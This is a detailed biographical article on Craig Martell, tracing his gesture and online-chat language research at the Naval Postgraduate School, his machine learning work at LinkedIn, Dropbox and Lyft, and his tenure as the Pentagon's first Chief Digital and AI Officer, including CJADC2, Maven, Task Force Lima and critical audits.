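# Craig Martell: career from the Naval Postgraduate School to Pentagon Chief Digital and AI Officer and after

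## Doctorate at Pennsylvania and language research at the Naval Postgraduate School

Craig Martell is an American computer scientist who in June 2022 became the first permanent head of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which promotes the use of data analysis and AI across the US Department of Defense. He came to that job from industry, and to industry from twelve years of teaching and research on how computers handle human language. In outline, the posts run as follows:

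- 2003 to 2015: computer science faculty, Naval Postgraduate School, Monterey, California
- mid-2010s to 2022: machine learning teams at LinkedIn, Dropbox and Lyft, in that order
- June 2022 to spring 2024: chief of the CDAO
- 2024 to 2025: the data-security company Cohesity, first as chief technology officer and then as chief AI officer
- from June 2025: chief technology officer of the weapons maker Lockheed Martin

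Most of this work involved machine learning, which means building a program by fitting a statistical model to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. For example, a program may need to decide whether "book" in a given sentence is a noun or a verb. Hand-written rules, such as treating it as a noun after "the", would soon run into exceptions. In machine learning, people instead mark the right answer in thousands of sentences, and the computer estimates from them how strongly each clue, such as the preceding word or a capital letter, goes with each answer. Such problems belong to natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that uses machines to analyse or produce human language.

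The marked sentences form a corpus, a collection of texts or recordings gathered for study, and marking them by an agreed scheme is called annotation. Developers train a model on one part of the labelled corpus and test it on another part that they held back. If the labels are wrong, the model learns the errors and is marked correct for repeating them in the test. A language model needs no such labels, because its task is to predict the next word of a text and the text itself contains the answer. Large language models, the kind behind today's chatbots, do this with enormous quantities of text. They came after Martell's years at the Naval Postgraduate School, and his research there and earlier depended on people labelling data by hand.

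### Gesture research at Pennsylvania

Martell studied political science and philosophy before computer science. An older version of Wikipedia's *Craig H. Martell* lists a bachelor's degree in political science from the Catholic University of America (1987), a master's in the same subject from Pennsylvania State University (1992) and a master's in philosophy from the New School for Social Research (1994), though it cites no source for them. His doctorate in computer and information science from the University of Pennsylvania is better sourced. Lockheed Martin (2025), announcing Martell's appointment there, dates it to 2005. NLET's *Craig Martell*, a profile by an education organisation that he advised as a volunteer, puts him on the Naval Postgraduate School's faculty from 2003 to 2015, so he began his research at Pennsylvania before taking the teaching post and received the degree about two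 years into it.

Martell's research was about gesture, and his dissertation very probably was too. *FORM*, his 2002 conference paper, sets out a scheme for describing how a speaker's arms and hands move, working from video alone. An annotator records where the upper arm is, which way the biceps points, what shape the hand has, and when each of these changes. The scheme deliberately leaves out what the gesture means, such as "waves goodbye", so researchers with rival theories of meaning could test them on the same data.

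For the upper arm, for example, the annotator first picks one of nine values for how far the arm is raised from the side of the body, from not at all to about 180 degrees. At a given angle the elbow can still be anywhere on a circle, so a second label gives its position on that circle, with seven values from "extremely inward" to "far behind". Three more labels give the direction of the biceps. If something blocks the view and the annotator has to guess, the annotator marks the guess for later users. Each moving part of the body has its own track, so the annotator can record a hand holding one shape while the arm moves.

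The scheme stores everything as a graph, with moments in the video as points and the events between them as links. Martell's example covers about two-thirds of a second of a lecture by the psychologist Brian MacWhinney. One link records a movement of the right hand and wrist between 1:13.34 and 1:13.57. Because every link refers to the same timeline, another researcher can add the words ("Does that make sense?"), the grammar or the pitch of the voice without changing the existing labels.

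To test whether two people would label the same movements in the same way, Martell had two trained annotators label about a minute and a half of the lecture. He compared their work on four stretches of movement, each running from one rest position to the next. One annotator found two further stretches that the other did not. With timing set aside, their labels matched exactly in 57 to 73 per cent of cases. Agreement rose to between 86 and 96 per cent if they only had to agree on which parts of the body mattered and in what respect, not on the values. When start and end times also had to match to a hundredth of a second, exact agreement fell to between 0 and 37.5 per cent.

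Some of that reflects the difficulty of the task, since one annotator who labelled the same clip twice also failed to reproduce the exact times. Martell concluded from this pilot, which used a very short clip, that agreement between two people was approaching one person's agreement with their own earlier labels. That looks fair for the structure of a movement but is generous for exact values. On the more complex of the two gestures tested both ways, the repeat annotator matched the earlier labels 86 per cent of the time, while two different people matched 57 per cent of the time.

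The project's corpus was also small. Martell, Howard and colleagues (2003) released twelve minutes of annotated video in *FORM2 Kinematic Gesture* and compared the scheme to phonetics, which describes speech sounds apart from their meaning. The second version also tracked the hand's position. According to the Linguistic Data Consortium's *FORM Annotation Codebook*, annotators recorded where the hand was in an imaginary box around the speaker, five cells long in each direction and centred on the solar plexus.

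A later experiment suggests the hand labelling was worthwhile. In *Using FORM Data to Predict Phase Labels*, Martell and Kroll (2006) trained models to predict whether a gesture was in its preparation, stroke (the main movement) or retraction phase. Models given the hand-made labels did significantly better than models given motion-capture recordings. This is surprising because motion capture measures position far more finely than a person choosing among nine values. Perhaps the annotators had already left out most of the irrelevant movement.

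### Teaching chat to a tagger

The US Navy runs the Naval Postgraduate School, a graduate university mainly for serving officers. Martell became a tenured professor there and was for a time associate chair of the computer science department. He also directed its natural language processing laboratory, where, according to his official CDAO biography, *Dr. Craig Martell*, he led large teams building prototype tools to analyse social media for Defense Department sponsors. He also published on controlling mixed groups of robots, but his best-documented research from these years is a corpus of online chat.

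In 2007 computers could process newspaper text fairly well but handled online chat poorly. The standard taggers, programs that label parts of speech, were trained on the Penn Treebank, a hand-labelled collection that drew heavily on the *Wall Street Journal*, and they labelled roughly 97 per cent of words correctly in similar text. They relied on standard spelling, full sentences and capitalised names. People in chat rooms drop all of these, and add emoticons and user names that look like no English word. Chat also requires different labelling rules. Newspaper annotators label a word as it stands on the page, but "its" and "it's" are interchangeable in chat, so GUCorpling's *chat part of speech tagging*, a set of guidelines for annotators, departs from that rule to avoid treating relaxed spelling as error.

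The natural remedy would have been to retrain a tagger on chat, but researchers had no annotated chat to train on, as Forsyth and Martell (2007) pointed out in *Lexical and Discourse Analysis of Online Chat Dialog*. Martell and Eric Forsyth, a student whose thesis he supervised, set out to build a corpus labeled with the part of speech of each word, the grammatical structure of each post, and each post's function in the conversation. The corpus they eventually released has the labels for part of speech and conversational function, but not those for grammatical structure.

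Linguists call the third kind of label a dialogue act. Asking, greeting and rejecting are dialogue acts, and the same words can express different ones. Researchers had studied them since the 1960s, mostly in speech. According to *Dialogue Act Classification in Group Chats with DAG-LSTMs* (2019), the largest resources were transcripts such as Switchboard, a set of 1,155 telephone conversations labeled with 42 different acts.

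An invented line shows both kinds of label at work:

> hiya anyone here from tx?

The line has six tokens, which are words or punctuation marks. "Hiya" is an interjection, "anyone" a noun, "here" an adverb, "from" a preposition and "tx" a proper noun, and the last token is the question mark. "Hiya" was probably absent from the text used to train a newspaper tagger, and "tx" lacks the capital letters that would be the best clue to its label. The dialogue act is a yes/no question. No verb shows this, so a program must rely on the question mark, which many chatters leave out. The line also opens with a greeting, but each post gets only one dialogue act, so an annotator has to decide that the question matters more.

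The posts came from age-specific chat rooms in October and November 2006. Forsyth (2007), in *Improving automated lexical and discourse analysis of online chat dialog*, reports saving 477,835 posts. The team labelled 10,567 of these, containing 45,068 tokens. That is a little over four tokens per post, which gives a tagger very little context. The team replaced every user name with a number, and people then read the posts to remove anything else that could identify someone.

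Forsyth, Lin and Martell (2010) describe two rounds of labelling in *NPS Internet Chatroom Conversations, Release 1.0*. In the first, a tagger trained on the Penn Treebank labelled 3,507 posts, helped by simple pattern-matching that picked out user names and emoticons. Similar patterns supplied a first guess at the dialogue acts. People then checked every label and corrected the wrong ones. For the remaining 7,060 posts, the team retrained the tagger on the Treebank and the corrected chat, and trained a small neural network on the corrected dialogue acts. People checked that output too. The method saves a lot of work because correcting a label is quicker than choosing one from scratch, and the second round starts from better guesses. Its known weakness is that tired checkers miss plausible errors.

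Forsyth reports that the programs were 90.8 per cent accurate for parts of speech and 83.2 per cent for dialogue acts. People had verified the labels in the released corpus, so these figures do not apply to it. If errors fell independently, a tagger that is right on 90.8 per cent of tokens would make at least one mistake in about a third of posts of this length. The dialogue-act program got one post in six wrong, even though some posts were easy, such as the automatic notices that the chat software prints when somebody enters or leaves. Both programs were still usable, and other researchers now had a common set of answers to measure against. Martell later described AI as a whole as "statistics at scale", which fits these two programs except that they worked on a small scale.

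Martell (2008), in *Naval Postgraduate School (NPS) Chat Corpus*, announced the corpus's release to linguists and promised more posts from more domains. According to the slides *NPS chat* (2015), Tam and Martell (2009) used the corpus to build a program that detects a chatter's age group, with the aim of detecting suspicious behaviour in chat. The program could be built because each file name gives the age group its chat room was meant for. But nobody checked the ages of the people typing, and those who lie about their age are exactly the ones such a program is supposed to catch. The slides also list a use closer to the school's main business, in which Rosa and Ellen (2009) created and tested methods for sorting short messages in military chat.

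Reliance on hand labelling weakened fairly soon. In *Improved Part-of-Speech Tagging for Online Conversational Text with Word Clusters*, Owoputi, O'Connor and colleagues (2013) raised accuracy on Twitter posts from 90 to 93 per cent and reported the best results on chat up to then. Part of the gain came from unannotated text, which their system used to group words that appear in similar contexts. An odd spelling could fall into the same group as the standard one, so the tagger could treat the two alike. They still needed labelled posts to train the tagger and measure its accuracy.

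### *Great Principles of Computing*

Many officers arrived at the school without a technical degree. Martell and Peter Denning, a colleague known for early work on computer memory, developed a way to help them catch up quickly. According to NLET, the method enabled these students to earn a master's degree in computer science and do technical research useful to the Navy. NLET gives no completion rates or comparison with an ordinary course, so it is hard to judge how much the method contributed. The method also led to a book, *Great Principles of Computing*, which MIT Press published in 2015.

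Denning and Martell object that people usually present computing as a list of technologies, so students who learn the list have to learn another one a few years later. They propose treating computing as the science of information processes and teaching the principles that stay true when the machines change. They sort these principles into six categories: communication (moving information reliably), computation (what a machine can and cannot work out), coordination (getting many agents to act together), recollection (storing and finding information), evaluation (predicting how a system will perform) and design (structuring a system so that it is reliable).

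Locality, the subject of much of Denning's earlier research, is a good example. Over any short period, a program tends to return to a small part of its data, so it helps to keep recently used data close at hand. Engineers applied this principle to the main memory of 1960s mainframes, and now apply it to the small, fast memories inside processors and to the servers that keep copies of popular web pages near their readers. Someone who understands locality can make sense of all three technologies and of those that replace them.

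Critics have long objected to calling computing a science, because science studies nature and computer scientists study things that people built. In their view, the field is a branch of engineering. Denning and Martell reply that information processes also occur in nature, usually citing the copying and reading of DNA, and that researchers can test claims about them by experiment. This reply works better for some of the book's categories than for others. Limits on what any machine can compute hold whether or not anyone builds one, but much of the design category is advice, learned from experience, about managing complexity. The categories also overlap, as with locality, which belongs to evaluation as much as to recollection. Denning and Martell accept this because they mean the categories as different views of one field.

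## Machine learning at LinkedIn, Dropbox and Lyft, and the move to the Pentagon

Martell left the Naval Postgraduate School for LinkedIn and spent about nine years in industry. He dated the move to 2013 in an Interactions podcast interview, *How Lyft Revolutionizes Ridesharing With Machine Learning*. NLET lists him on the school's faculty until 2015, so the two jobs may have overlapped, perhaps because he was on leave. He told MIT Sloan Management Review that he spent about six years at LinkedIn and one at Dropbox before joining Lyft.

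That puts his move to Dropbox around the start of 2019 and to Lyft in early 2020. ELC, a network of software engineering leaders, lists him as Dropbox's head of machine intelligence for a June 2019 talk. Defense News reported in *Why Martell left Lyft for Pentagon's top AI job* (2022) that he spent just over two years at Lyft.

### LinkedIn and the AI Academy

A copy of the Pentagon office's leadership page, *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office*, lists three jobs Martell held at LinkedIn, apparently with the latest first, but gives only their titles and no dates. If that order is right, he began as head of machine learning engineering for data standardization, spam and NLP, then ran engineering for LinkedIn's learning products, and finally ran machine learning for Sales Solutions, which sells tools for finding customers.

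Data standardization matters to LinkedIn because members type in their own job titles. For example, one member might write "Senior Software Engineer", another "Sr. SWE" and a third "senior s/w engr (payments)". A recruiter who searches for the first title would miss the other two members. Standardization assigns all three to a single entry in a fixed list of titles. Simple rules first make changes such as expanding "Sr." to "senior". The program then compares the result with the entries on the list and picks the most probable, or none if nothing is close.

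Some job titles are ambiguous. "PM" can mean product manager or project manager, and an associate at a law firm does a different job from an associate in a shop, so a model also has to consider the employer and skills listed on the profile. This is the usual approach, though not necessarily the one Martell's team took. Interpreting these titles is much like interpreting "tx" in a chat room, and also depends on hand-labelled examples.

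By 2018 LinkedIn used AI in nearly all its products and struggled to hire people who could build it. Martell led the development of the AI Academy, a training programme for the company's staff. GeekWire reported in May 2018 that the academy would begin with engineers, product managers and executives, and that LinkedIn hoped eventually to reach every employee. The first group of engineers had just started. The classes came in four increasingly detailed levels. Business Recorder reported that experts from LinkedIn's AI team would teach them.

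SiliconANGLE's *With new training academy, LinkedIn aims to overcome AI skills shortage* (2018) describes two of the courses in more detail. Engineers took five one-day classes on building an AI product from start to finish, then spent a month as apprentices with the core AI team. Product managers got one day of training. "We aren't trying to turn every engineer into an AI Ph.D", Martell wrote when he announced the programme. He wanted people to learn which problems AI can and can't solve, which he considered one of the hardest things to learn in applied AI.

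The curriculum also covered ethics, including how to choose training data without bias and why to check a model's results separately for each group of users. Overall accuracy can hide poor results for one group. For example, a model that is right 99 per cent of the time for nine-tenths of users and 59 per cent of the time for the rest is still 95 per cent accurate overall.

Coverage of the AI Academy's launch relied on Martell's own blog post and came too early to show how many people finished or what they went on to build. Martell probably shared the work of building it. SANS Institute's *Erik Buchanan*, a biography of the engineer who led AI for LinkedIn's hiring products, credits Buchanan with building the academy.

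### Dropbox and Lyft

Little is documented about Martell's job at Dropbox beyond its title, which appears as both "head of machine intelligence" and "head of machine learning". The difference hardly matters, since Dropbox used "machine intelligence" for the range of applied machine learning, from simple classifiers to deep neural networks.

Martell has said that when Dropbox built image search, his team asked groups of employees from different backgrounds to search for things that had caused them problems in other systems. Where the results were wrong, the team gathered new data to correct them. He gave MIT Sloan Management Review the example of facial recognition that failed on Black women because white male researchers had collected the training pictures from the people around them. He argued that developers have blind spots about their own data, so they need a diverse workforce to try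 the system and then have to collect the missing data. But the method depends on who works at the company, so a group with no employees there would go untested.

At Lyft he ran LyftML, which had two teams. Applied ML lent its experts to other parts of the company for difficult problems, and the platform team built shared tools for developing and running models. Aerospace America, reporting on a talk he gave years later, describes the Lyft work as optimising maps and rider pickups. Martell recalled that it needed a lot of computing power, though less than large language models do.

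He was more specific while he still worked at Lyft. In the Interactions interview, he described the predictions the app makes between a passenger opening it and a car arriving. It suggests a destination, ranks the ride types for that passenger, and quotes a price before Lyft knows which driver will take the trip. It also estimates when the driver will arrive. If the estimate is too long, the passenger opens Uber instead, and if the driver takes three minutes rather than the estimated two, the passenger gets angry and may cancel during the third. Martell added that Lyft's product teams had their own scientists and did much of this work independently of him.

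The platform team's tools were meant to help ordinary engineers gather data, choose and train a model, check whether it was helping the business, and retrain it as conditions changed. This work had once required a specialist with a doctorate. Martell thought of every model as a hypothesis about behaviour, for example that people will book more rides if the app lists the cheapest first. A company can test that by showing some users the new order and others the old one, then comparing bookings. He wanted engineers to involve designers too, because the colour of a button could affect the result.

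Martell estimated that the model had shrunk from about 85 per cent of the problem to 15 per cent. The rest was engineering, such as keeping the data clean and delivering it on time. These figures are impressions from someone whose own team built that engineering. The shift is plausible, though, because by then a programmer could call a ready-made algorithm in a few lines of code, but Lyft still had to produce clean records of its own pickups.

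Martell wanted senior managers to understand that labelled data is expensive and can take three to six months to collect, and that the first model will probably be poor because it has learned from a small sample. In Metacast's *Leading AI/ML Teams with Craig Martell*, he advised companies starting out in AI to make an excellent data scientist one of their first hires, even if that person can't write code.

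Martell thinks product managers should decide which kind of mistake a model makes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages are spam, and a filter flags 80 messages, 72 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that are spam, is 72 out of 80, or 90 per cent. Its recall, the share of all spam that it catches, is 72 out of 100, or 72 per cent. Setting the filter to flag messages more readily raises recall but usually lowers precision.

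Martell's examples show why the right balance depends on the product. Someone searching for documents wants the top results to be relevant and seldom minds if the program misses a few others. A Lyft passenger who gets a wrong suggestion can type in the destination, which he called a "human escape hatch". A self-driving car has no such fallback, so it must neither miss a pedestrian nor keep braking for pedestrians who aren't there.

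During these years Martell also taught machine learning as an adjunct professor at Northeastern University's Seattle campus, in Align, a computer science program for graduates of other subjects. The Org, a directory of company staff, lists the teaching as 2018 to 2022, but it wrongly lists the same dates for his time at Lyft, so the start date is uncertain.

### Why the Pentagon created the office

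In December 2021, while Martell was at Lyft, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks ordered the creation of a chief digital and artificial intelligence officer. Hicks wrote that many parts of the department had made progress with data and AI but that their work needed "stronger alignment and synchronization". Her two founding memos, which the department published together as Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), brought four existing bodies under the new chief from 1 February 2022:

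- the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the department had founded in 2018 to speed up the military's use of AI
- the Defense Digital Service, a team of software specialists
- the office of the chief data officer
- the Office of Advancing Analytics, which ran the data platform Advana and came from the department's finance side

The CDAO fully absorbed the first of these. Federal News Network's *Pentagon to reshuffle leadership roles for AI, data, digital services* (2021) noted that the Defense Digital Service no longer reported directly to the department's leadership. A 2019 law required the chief data officer to report through the chief information officer, who runs the department's networks, so Hicks could move the staff to the CDAO but not the formal reporting line. She asked for a draft law to fix this.

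Hicks also had to define the limits of the new chief's authority. The Department of Defense's *Role Clarity for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022) left cybersecurity, cloud computing and networks with the chief information officer. The under secretary for research and engineering led AI policy from basic research to early prototypes, and the CDAO led it from operational prototypes to use.

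John Sherman, the chief information officer, ran the CDAO as acting chief until June 2022. He testified in that role in May, at a hearing recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense Information Technology, Digital Developments, and Artificial Intelligence* (2023). James Langevin, the subcommittee's chairman, supported the merger because he thought useful AI models need good data, so the people working on each should not be in separate organisations. But he warned that Sherman's two jobs would always border on each other, and that the army, navy and air force had no obvious counterpart to the new chief.

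Margaret Palmieri, the deputy chief, told the subcommittee that her staff were going through more than 40 founding documents that mentioned the old bodies or their duties, and had found about 21 working groups with some oversight of the same issues. They had already closed some of the groups. Jim Banks, the senior Republican, thought the new office was a wise move but expected no benefit for months, because Martell had not yet arrived.

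### An outsider's appointment

The Department of Defense named Martell on 25 April 2022 in *DoD Announces Dr. Craig Martell as Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer*. Hicks said she wanted the department to develop and field AI, data analytics and machine learning faster, and that she thought Martell's "cutting-edge industry experience" would help.

Hicks's remarks that June, published by Joint Base San Antonio, help explain the choice. She said the department was "under-gunned" in analysis for an organisation of its size. She meant to change its culture by finding tools that commanders could not live without, which is close to how a technology company wins users. Unlike in a private company, she added, the law gives the department's parts separate mandates that don't always match what its leaders want, and Congress has its own views.

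Despite his years at a Navy school, Martell had never worked in the Pentagon bureaucracy, and this was the side of the job he knew least. In his first public account of the job, an interview on 21 April for Breaking Defense's *Lyft exec Craig Martell tapped as Pentagon's AI chief*, he admitted he did not yet know "what levers to pull". Palmieri, who had founded the Navy's Digital Warfare Office, was there partly to make up for Martell's inexperience. Martell thought he could bring industry's habit of trying something, seeing that it doesn't work and quickly trying something else.

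Martell planned to begin by identifying the office's "marquee customers", its most important users, and finding out what was broken in its people, platforms, processes and tools. He expected this to take three to six months. The findings would also guide how he spent the roughly $600 million the Pentagon had requested for the office for fiscal 2023. He wanted to find where AI would help military missions most and have the office build for those needs, rather than build something and hope people would use it.

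The approach came directly from his product work, but Lyft could detect failures sooner than the Pentagon could. When a passenger disliked an arrival estimate and opened another app, Lyft could count the lost ride within minutes. A commander with a poor data system usually has no other system to switch to.

Martell started on 6 June 2022, five days after the office reached what the department calls full operating capability. The 960th Cyberspace Wing's *Digital transformation, AI important in keeping battlefield edge, leaders say* quotes Sherman as saying on 8 June that Martell had been in the job for three days, which implies the start date. Martell had taken a pay cut. He told a Pentagon conference that week that when the deputy secretary offers you such a post, "you have to think really hard about why you wouldn't take the job".

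Biographies disagree about whom Martell reported to. Lawfare, for example, says he reported directly to the secretary of defense. But the founding memos from Hicks, the deputy secretary, had the chief report directly to her, and through her to the secretary. They remained in force until November 2024, when Hicks replaced them with the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 5105.89 Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024), under which the chief reports directly to the secretary. Martell had left that spring, so he reported directly to the deputy secretary throughout his tenure. The later directive may explain some of the confusion.

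At the June conference he was already more cautious about industry as a model. He said that some of the department's work could not be run like a company, and he wanted to make it more efficient while keeping what was distinctive about it. GovCIO Media's *DOD CDAO Top Goals Include Improving User Experience, JADC2* lists a better experience for users of the department's software among his first priorities. He also saw no sense in the Pentagon building what it could buy from industry, and wanted it to look to start-ups as well as large suppliers.

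## Running the Pentagon's digital and AI office, 2022 to 2024

Martell spent his first months in office surveying the department's data and AI, as he had planned. Out of this came the AI hierarchy of needs, a picture of AI as the top of a pyramid that rests on good data and analytics. He described it to Congress in March 2023. The hearing transcript, House Armed Services Committee's *Defense in a Digital Era* (2024), gives these layers, from the bottom up:

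- enablers: skilled staff, culture and leadership, along with the storage, security and computing that Sherman's office supplied
- quality data, which Martell called his top priority
- analytics and metrics, such as a dashboard that shows commanders what equipment they have and where it is
- AI, with what he called scaffolding: the services a team needs around a model, such as data labelling

Long-range fire at sea shows why the order matters. A set of CDAO slides lists what developers must do before their software can help: find the data, get permission to use them, bring in several feeds, convert them and pass the results to other programs. Suppose a model recommends which ship should fire at an enemy vessel, and one feed gives the vessel's position 20 minutes late without a timestamp. At 30 knots, the vessel has moved 10 nautical miles. The model uses the old position and may pick a ship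 that is out of range. A better model would make the same mistake, because nothing in its input shows that the position is old. The metrics layer could expose the fault, but only if somebody records the vessel's actual position.

Gallagher, the Republican who chaired the subcommittee, saw a tension between this long repair work and commanders' urgent needs. Martell replied that the hierarchy was a logical order and that the office would work on every layer at once. His rule was "no new bad," meaning that the military would have to act on flawed old records for now, but new systems should produce usable ones. He agreed with another member, Morgan Luttrell, that this would be slow.

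He also had limited power over the data. At a second hearing, in March 2024, Seth Moulton complained that the department downloads data from F-35 missions and then throws them away for lack of storage. Martell called such data "exhaust" but could not say when the practice would stop. The hearing transcript, *The Technology and AI Fight for 21st-Century Operations* (House Armed Services Committee, 2025), shows that he later referred the question to the fighter programme's chief data officer.

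### CJADC2

The biggest test of the data-first approach was Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), the programme to share data among US and allied forces. In *Defense Command and Control* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how analysts in operations centres read data from several screens and type them into another system. The military calls this method the "swivel chair". It is slow, and software cannot analyse data that sit in separate systems.

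Martell's remedy was a "data integration layer". It had a catalogue to help developers find data and standard connections that let their programs fetch it. He compared the data to a word-processing document that either Google's or Microsoft's software can open. Commanders could then choose different applications and still use the same data, and a small company could sell an application without first building a whole system. He promised a prototype by the end of May 2023.

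The office tested this work in the Global Information Dominance Experiments, a series that Hicks had told it to revive in 2022. It ran four in 2023, on working military networks with live data. Software engineers and the people who held the data sat beside military users, and Martell said they could deliver changes within days. DefenseScoop (2024), a news site that covers Pentagon technology, reported that in the summer of 2023 Hicks ordered a "minimum viable capability" by the end of the year. In industry, that term means a first version good enough to use.

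According to Martell's *Statement for the Record* (2024), the department declared that it had met this goal during the last experiment of 2023. Hicks publicly announced this on 21 February 2024. She called the capability "real and ready now" (C4ISRNET, 2024) but would not say where it was or what it was for. The teams had taken six months, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Hicks Announces Delivery of Initial CJADC2 Capability*.

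US Central Command told GAO that it could identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours after adopting methods from one experiment. That figure measures speed and doesn't show how often the targets were correct, but it is better evidence than the announcement because it comes from a command that used the methods. The office also joined two large data systems so that planners could see immediately whether a plan would run into supply problems.

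GAO was more critical of the programme as a whole. The department had no framework to guide spending on CJADC2 or track its progress, and several commands could not explain how their projects contributed. A joint team that the office helped lead did not finish its list of 12 functions for CJADC2 systems until October 2024, six months after Martell left.

Martell had opposed tighter central control. When Luttrell asked him about giving his post the power to direct the services' CJADC2 work, he answered that people close to a problem understand it best and that the centre would impose "one-size-fits-all" solutions. He wanted authority only over how data passed between systems. GAO's findings do not really refute his position, because commands told its auditors that they wanted meaningful but flexible guidance, which falls well short of orders about what to build.

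Martell's plan to put "the tech before the policy" looks weaker. He expected that once data began to flow, officials would have to settle who could see what, but GAO found obstacles that a working prototype could not remove. If Australia and Japan each share data with the United States but have no agreement with each other, they cannot join the same network. Secrecy markings that exclude foreigners are also hard to change once applied.

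The data layer did not develop as Martell had described. In March 2024 he said the office had built it mostly with Palantir and Anduril, and should publish requirements within three to six months so that others could join. In May, under new leadership, the office announced Open DAGIR, a set of contracting arrangements meant to bring in more suppliers. Its officials later told GAO that the department would have no single integration layer, and that they now used the term for a computing environment that connects data held in many places. Officials elsewhere still worried about depending on one contractor's AI software.

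### The 2023 strategy, Maven and other projects

On 2 November 2023 Hicks published the *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy*, which the office had prepared. It replaced separate strategies for AI (2018) and data (2020), in keeping with Martell's view that AI is one use of data. It called for a trained workforce, rapid experiments and closer work with allies, and left much of the development work to the services and commands. GAO closed an earlier recommendation on AI strategy as implemented, citing this document.

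The office also released a Responsible AI Toolkit, which takes a project team through the department's ethical principles and helps it record and fix problems. The aim was "justified confidence", meaning that users trust a system because measurements show it works within stated limits. The toolkit was voluntary.

Project Maven had begun in 2017 as an effort to find objects in drone video automatically. When the department split the project, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency took the work on imagery and the CDAO took the rest. In fiscal 2023 the CDAO had $36.8 million to put AI into the combatant commands, which direct operations in each region. The money paid for a limited rollout of the Maven Smart System, software that commanders use to view battlefield data and find targets.

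Martell asked Congress for $225.5 million for fiscal 2024 and said the money would not meet demand. About $127.5 million of that was for commanders' applications, $54 million for the data layer and $44 million for experiments. Although the office put data first, it planned to spend more than half of this money on applications. The split is understandable because licences for finished software are expensive and useful applications give commanders a reason to share their data.

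One smaller project came straight from his earlier career. Martell thought the department should label its own training data, since its people know what they want a model to detect, and had been wrong to leave this to contractors. By 2024 the office was piloting a shared labelling service, at first for images. Martell's written statement also gives figures for several other projects, which come from the office itself:

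| Project | In place by March 2024 | Still planned |
|---|---|---|
| Advana, the department's data platform | more than 100,000 users | more than 150,000 users during fiscal 2024 |
| Pulse, dashboards for senior leaders | 105 of 119 priority measures calculated from data | links from all measures to official data sources |
| Tradewinds, an online marketplace for AI suppliers | 119 products approved from 419 submissions, and 13 contracts | further contracts |
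| Smart Sensor, AI that detects objects on board a Reaper drone | test flights and a trial deployment in the Pacific | first Marine Corps use in late 2025 |

The Smart Sensor team had to retrain its system for the Pacific because the earlier version was for missions over land. Martell expected the same problem in any war, since a model learns from past data and fighting changes the data it receives. The department therefore needed to keep measuring its models after delivery and retrain them when they got worse. He told the subcommittee that he wished he had got further with this and that it would be the main task he left to his successor.

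### Task Force Lima

Hicks set up Task Force Lima under the CDAO in August 2023 to study the uses and risks of generative AI. By March 2024 it had assessed more than 200 possible uses from across the department. Bill Streilein, the CDAO's chief technology officer, said the most promising were in back-office work, such as filling in forms and summarising documents. He also saw promise in intelligence analysis, because analysts already routinely check unreliable information.

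The task force planned a "maturity model" to help buyers compare companies' claims with what their products could do. Breaking Defense's *‘Useful’ or ‘dangerous’* (2024) explains that the idea came from self-driving cars, which the industry rates from level 0 (the driver does everything) to level 5 (the car never needs a driver). The version for language models would have five levels, based on how far a model could be relied on to ensure its own answers were accurate and complete. It would come with test data and a procedure for fitting a model of a given level into a user's work.

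One weakness of the comparison is that a driver can usually see when a car leaves its lane, but a reader may not notice a false sentence in a fluent summary. That was Martell's main worry about these models, and the test data were therefore probably the most important part of the plan. Streilein promised version 1.0 for the end of June 2024, so it was still unfinished when Martell left.

### The staff survey and the auditors

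In May 2023 the office's staff gave its leaders a poor rating. DefenseScoop's *CDAO leadership responds to extremely low rating from personnel* (2023) drew on slides from a staff meeting on 10 May. The office scored the department's annual survey by subtracting the percentage of negative answers from the percentage of positive ones, so scores could run from –100 to 100. A score of –17 could mean, for example, that 30 per cent of answers were positive and 47 per cent negative.

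| Category | CDAO | Department average |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | –17 | 25 |
| Engagement | 27 | 55 |
| Culture | 49 | 61 |
| Enablement | 56 | 54 |

The leadership score was the only negative score in any category across the department. Martell said nearly all staff had responded, so a few unhappy people cannot explain it. The questions asked how well information moved through the office and whether leaders dealt with problems early. Martell blamed the merger of four organisations and staff turnover, among other things. He promised training for supervisors, updates every two weeks and three internal surveys a year.

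Gallagher and Ro Khanna, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked Martell for a briefing by 30 June. In their letter, which WisPolitics published in full, they wrote that the office's scores were at the bottom of the department. That cannot be true of every category, because the office was slightly above average on enablement. DefenseScoop's *Bipartisan lawmakers seek briefing on CDAO’s efforts to address low workforce morale* (2023) shows that the lawmakers' main concern was leadership, where the gap was 42 points.

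Gallagher raised the survey again in March 2024. Martell said he had at first put getting things done ahead of communicating with staff, "and I own that". He added that the merger had stopped some people from doing work they cared about. He expected good results from the next survey, due that April.

At the same hearing, Gallagher asked how Martell would measure his own tenure. "Massive increase in demand for getting it right", Martell replied. He said that a year earlier people across the department had not known what he meant by getting the data right, and now they did. He said demand had grown "not quite exponentially but geometrically", two terms that mean much the same thing, but he gave no figure.

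This was a retreat from his answer to a similar question in March 2023, when he wanted to measure outcomes: how soon people could use a new tool, and how many decisions in each command and senior meeting drew on data. He admitted then that he did not yet know how to measure all of this. Demand matters because the office could not simply give orders, and the figures for Advana suggest that the demand was real. But demand does not show whether people got the better data they wanted.

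Auditors found gaps in the lower layers of Martell's hierarchy. In June 2023, GAO reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the department had no common guidance on buying AI and no timetable for writing any. DefenseScoop (2023) noted that the creation of the CDAO had paused that work. In December, a second GAO report, also titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), found that the department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which jobs needed AI skills. The department later set March 2027 as the date for finishing that task, and as of September 2025 GAO still listed its recommendations to the office as open.

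The DoD Inspector General examined the office's authority in *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office …* (2024) and found that the office's charter and the plan for carrying out the 2023 strategy were both still drafts in June 2024. More than 60 official documents still assigned duties to the four bodies that had merged in 2022. The office and the chief information officer also disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" meant, although Hicks had made the office responsible for creating it.

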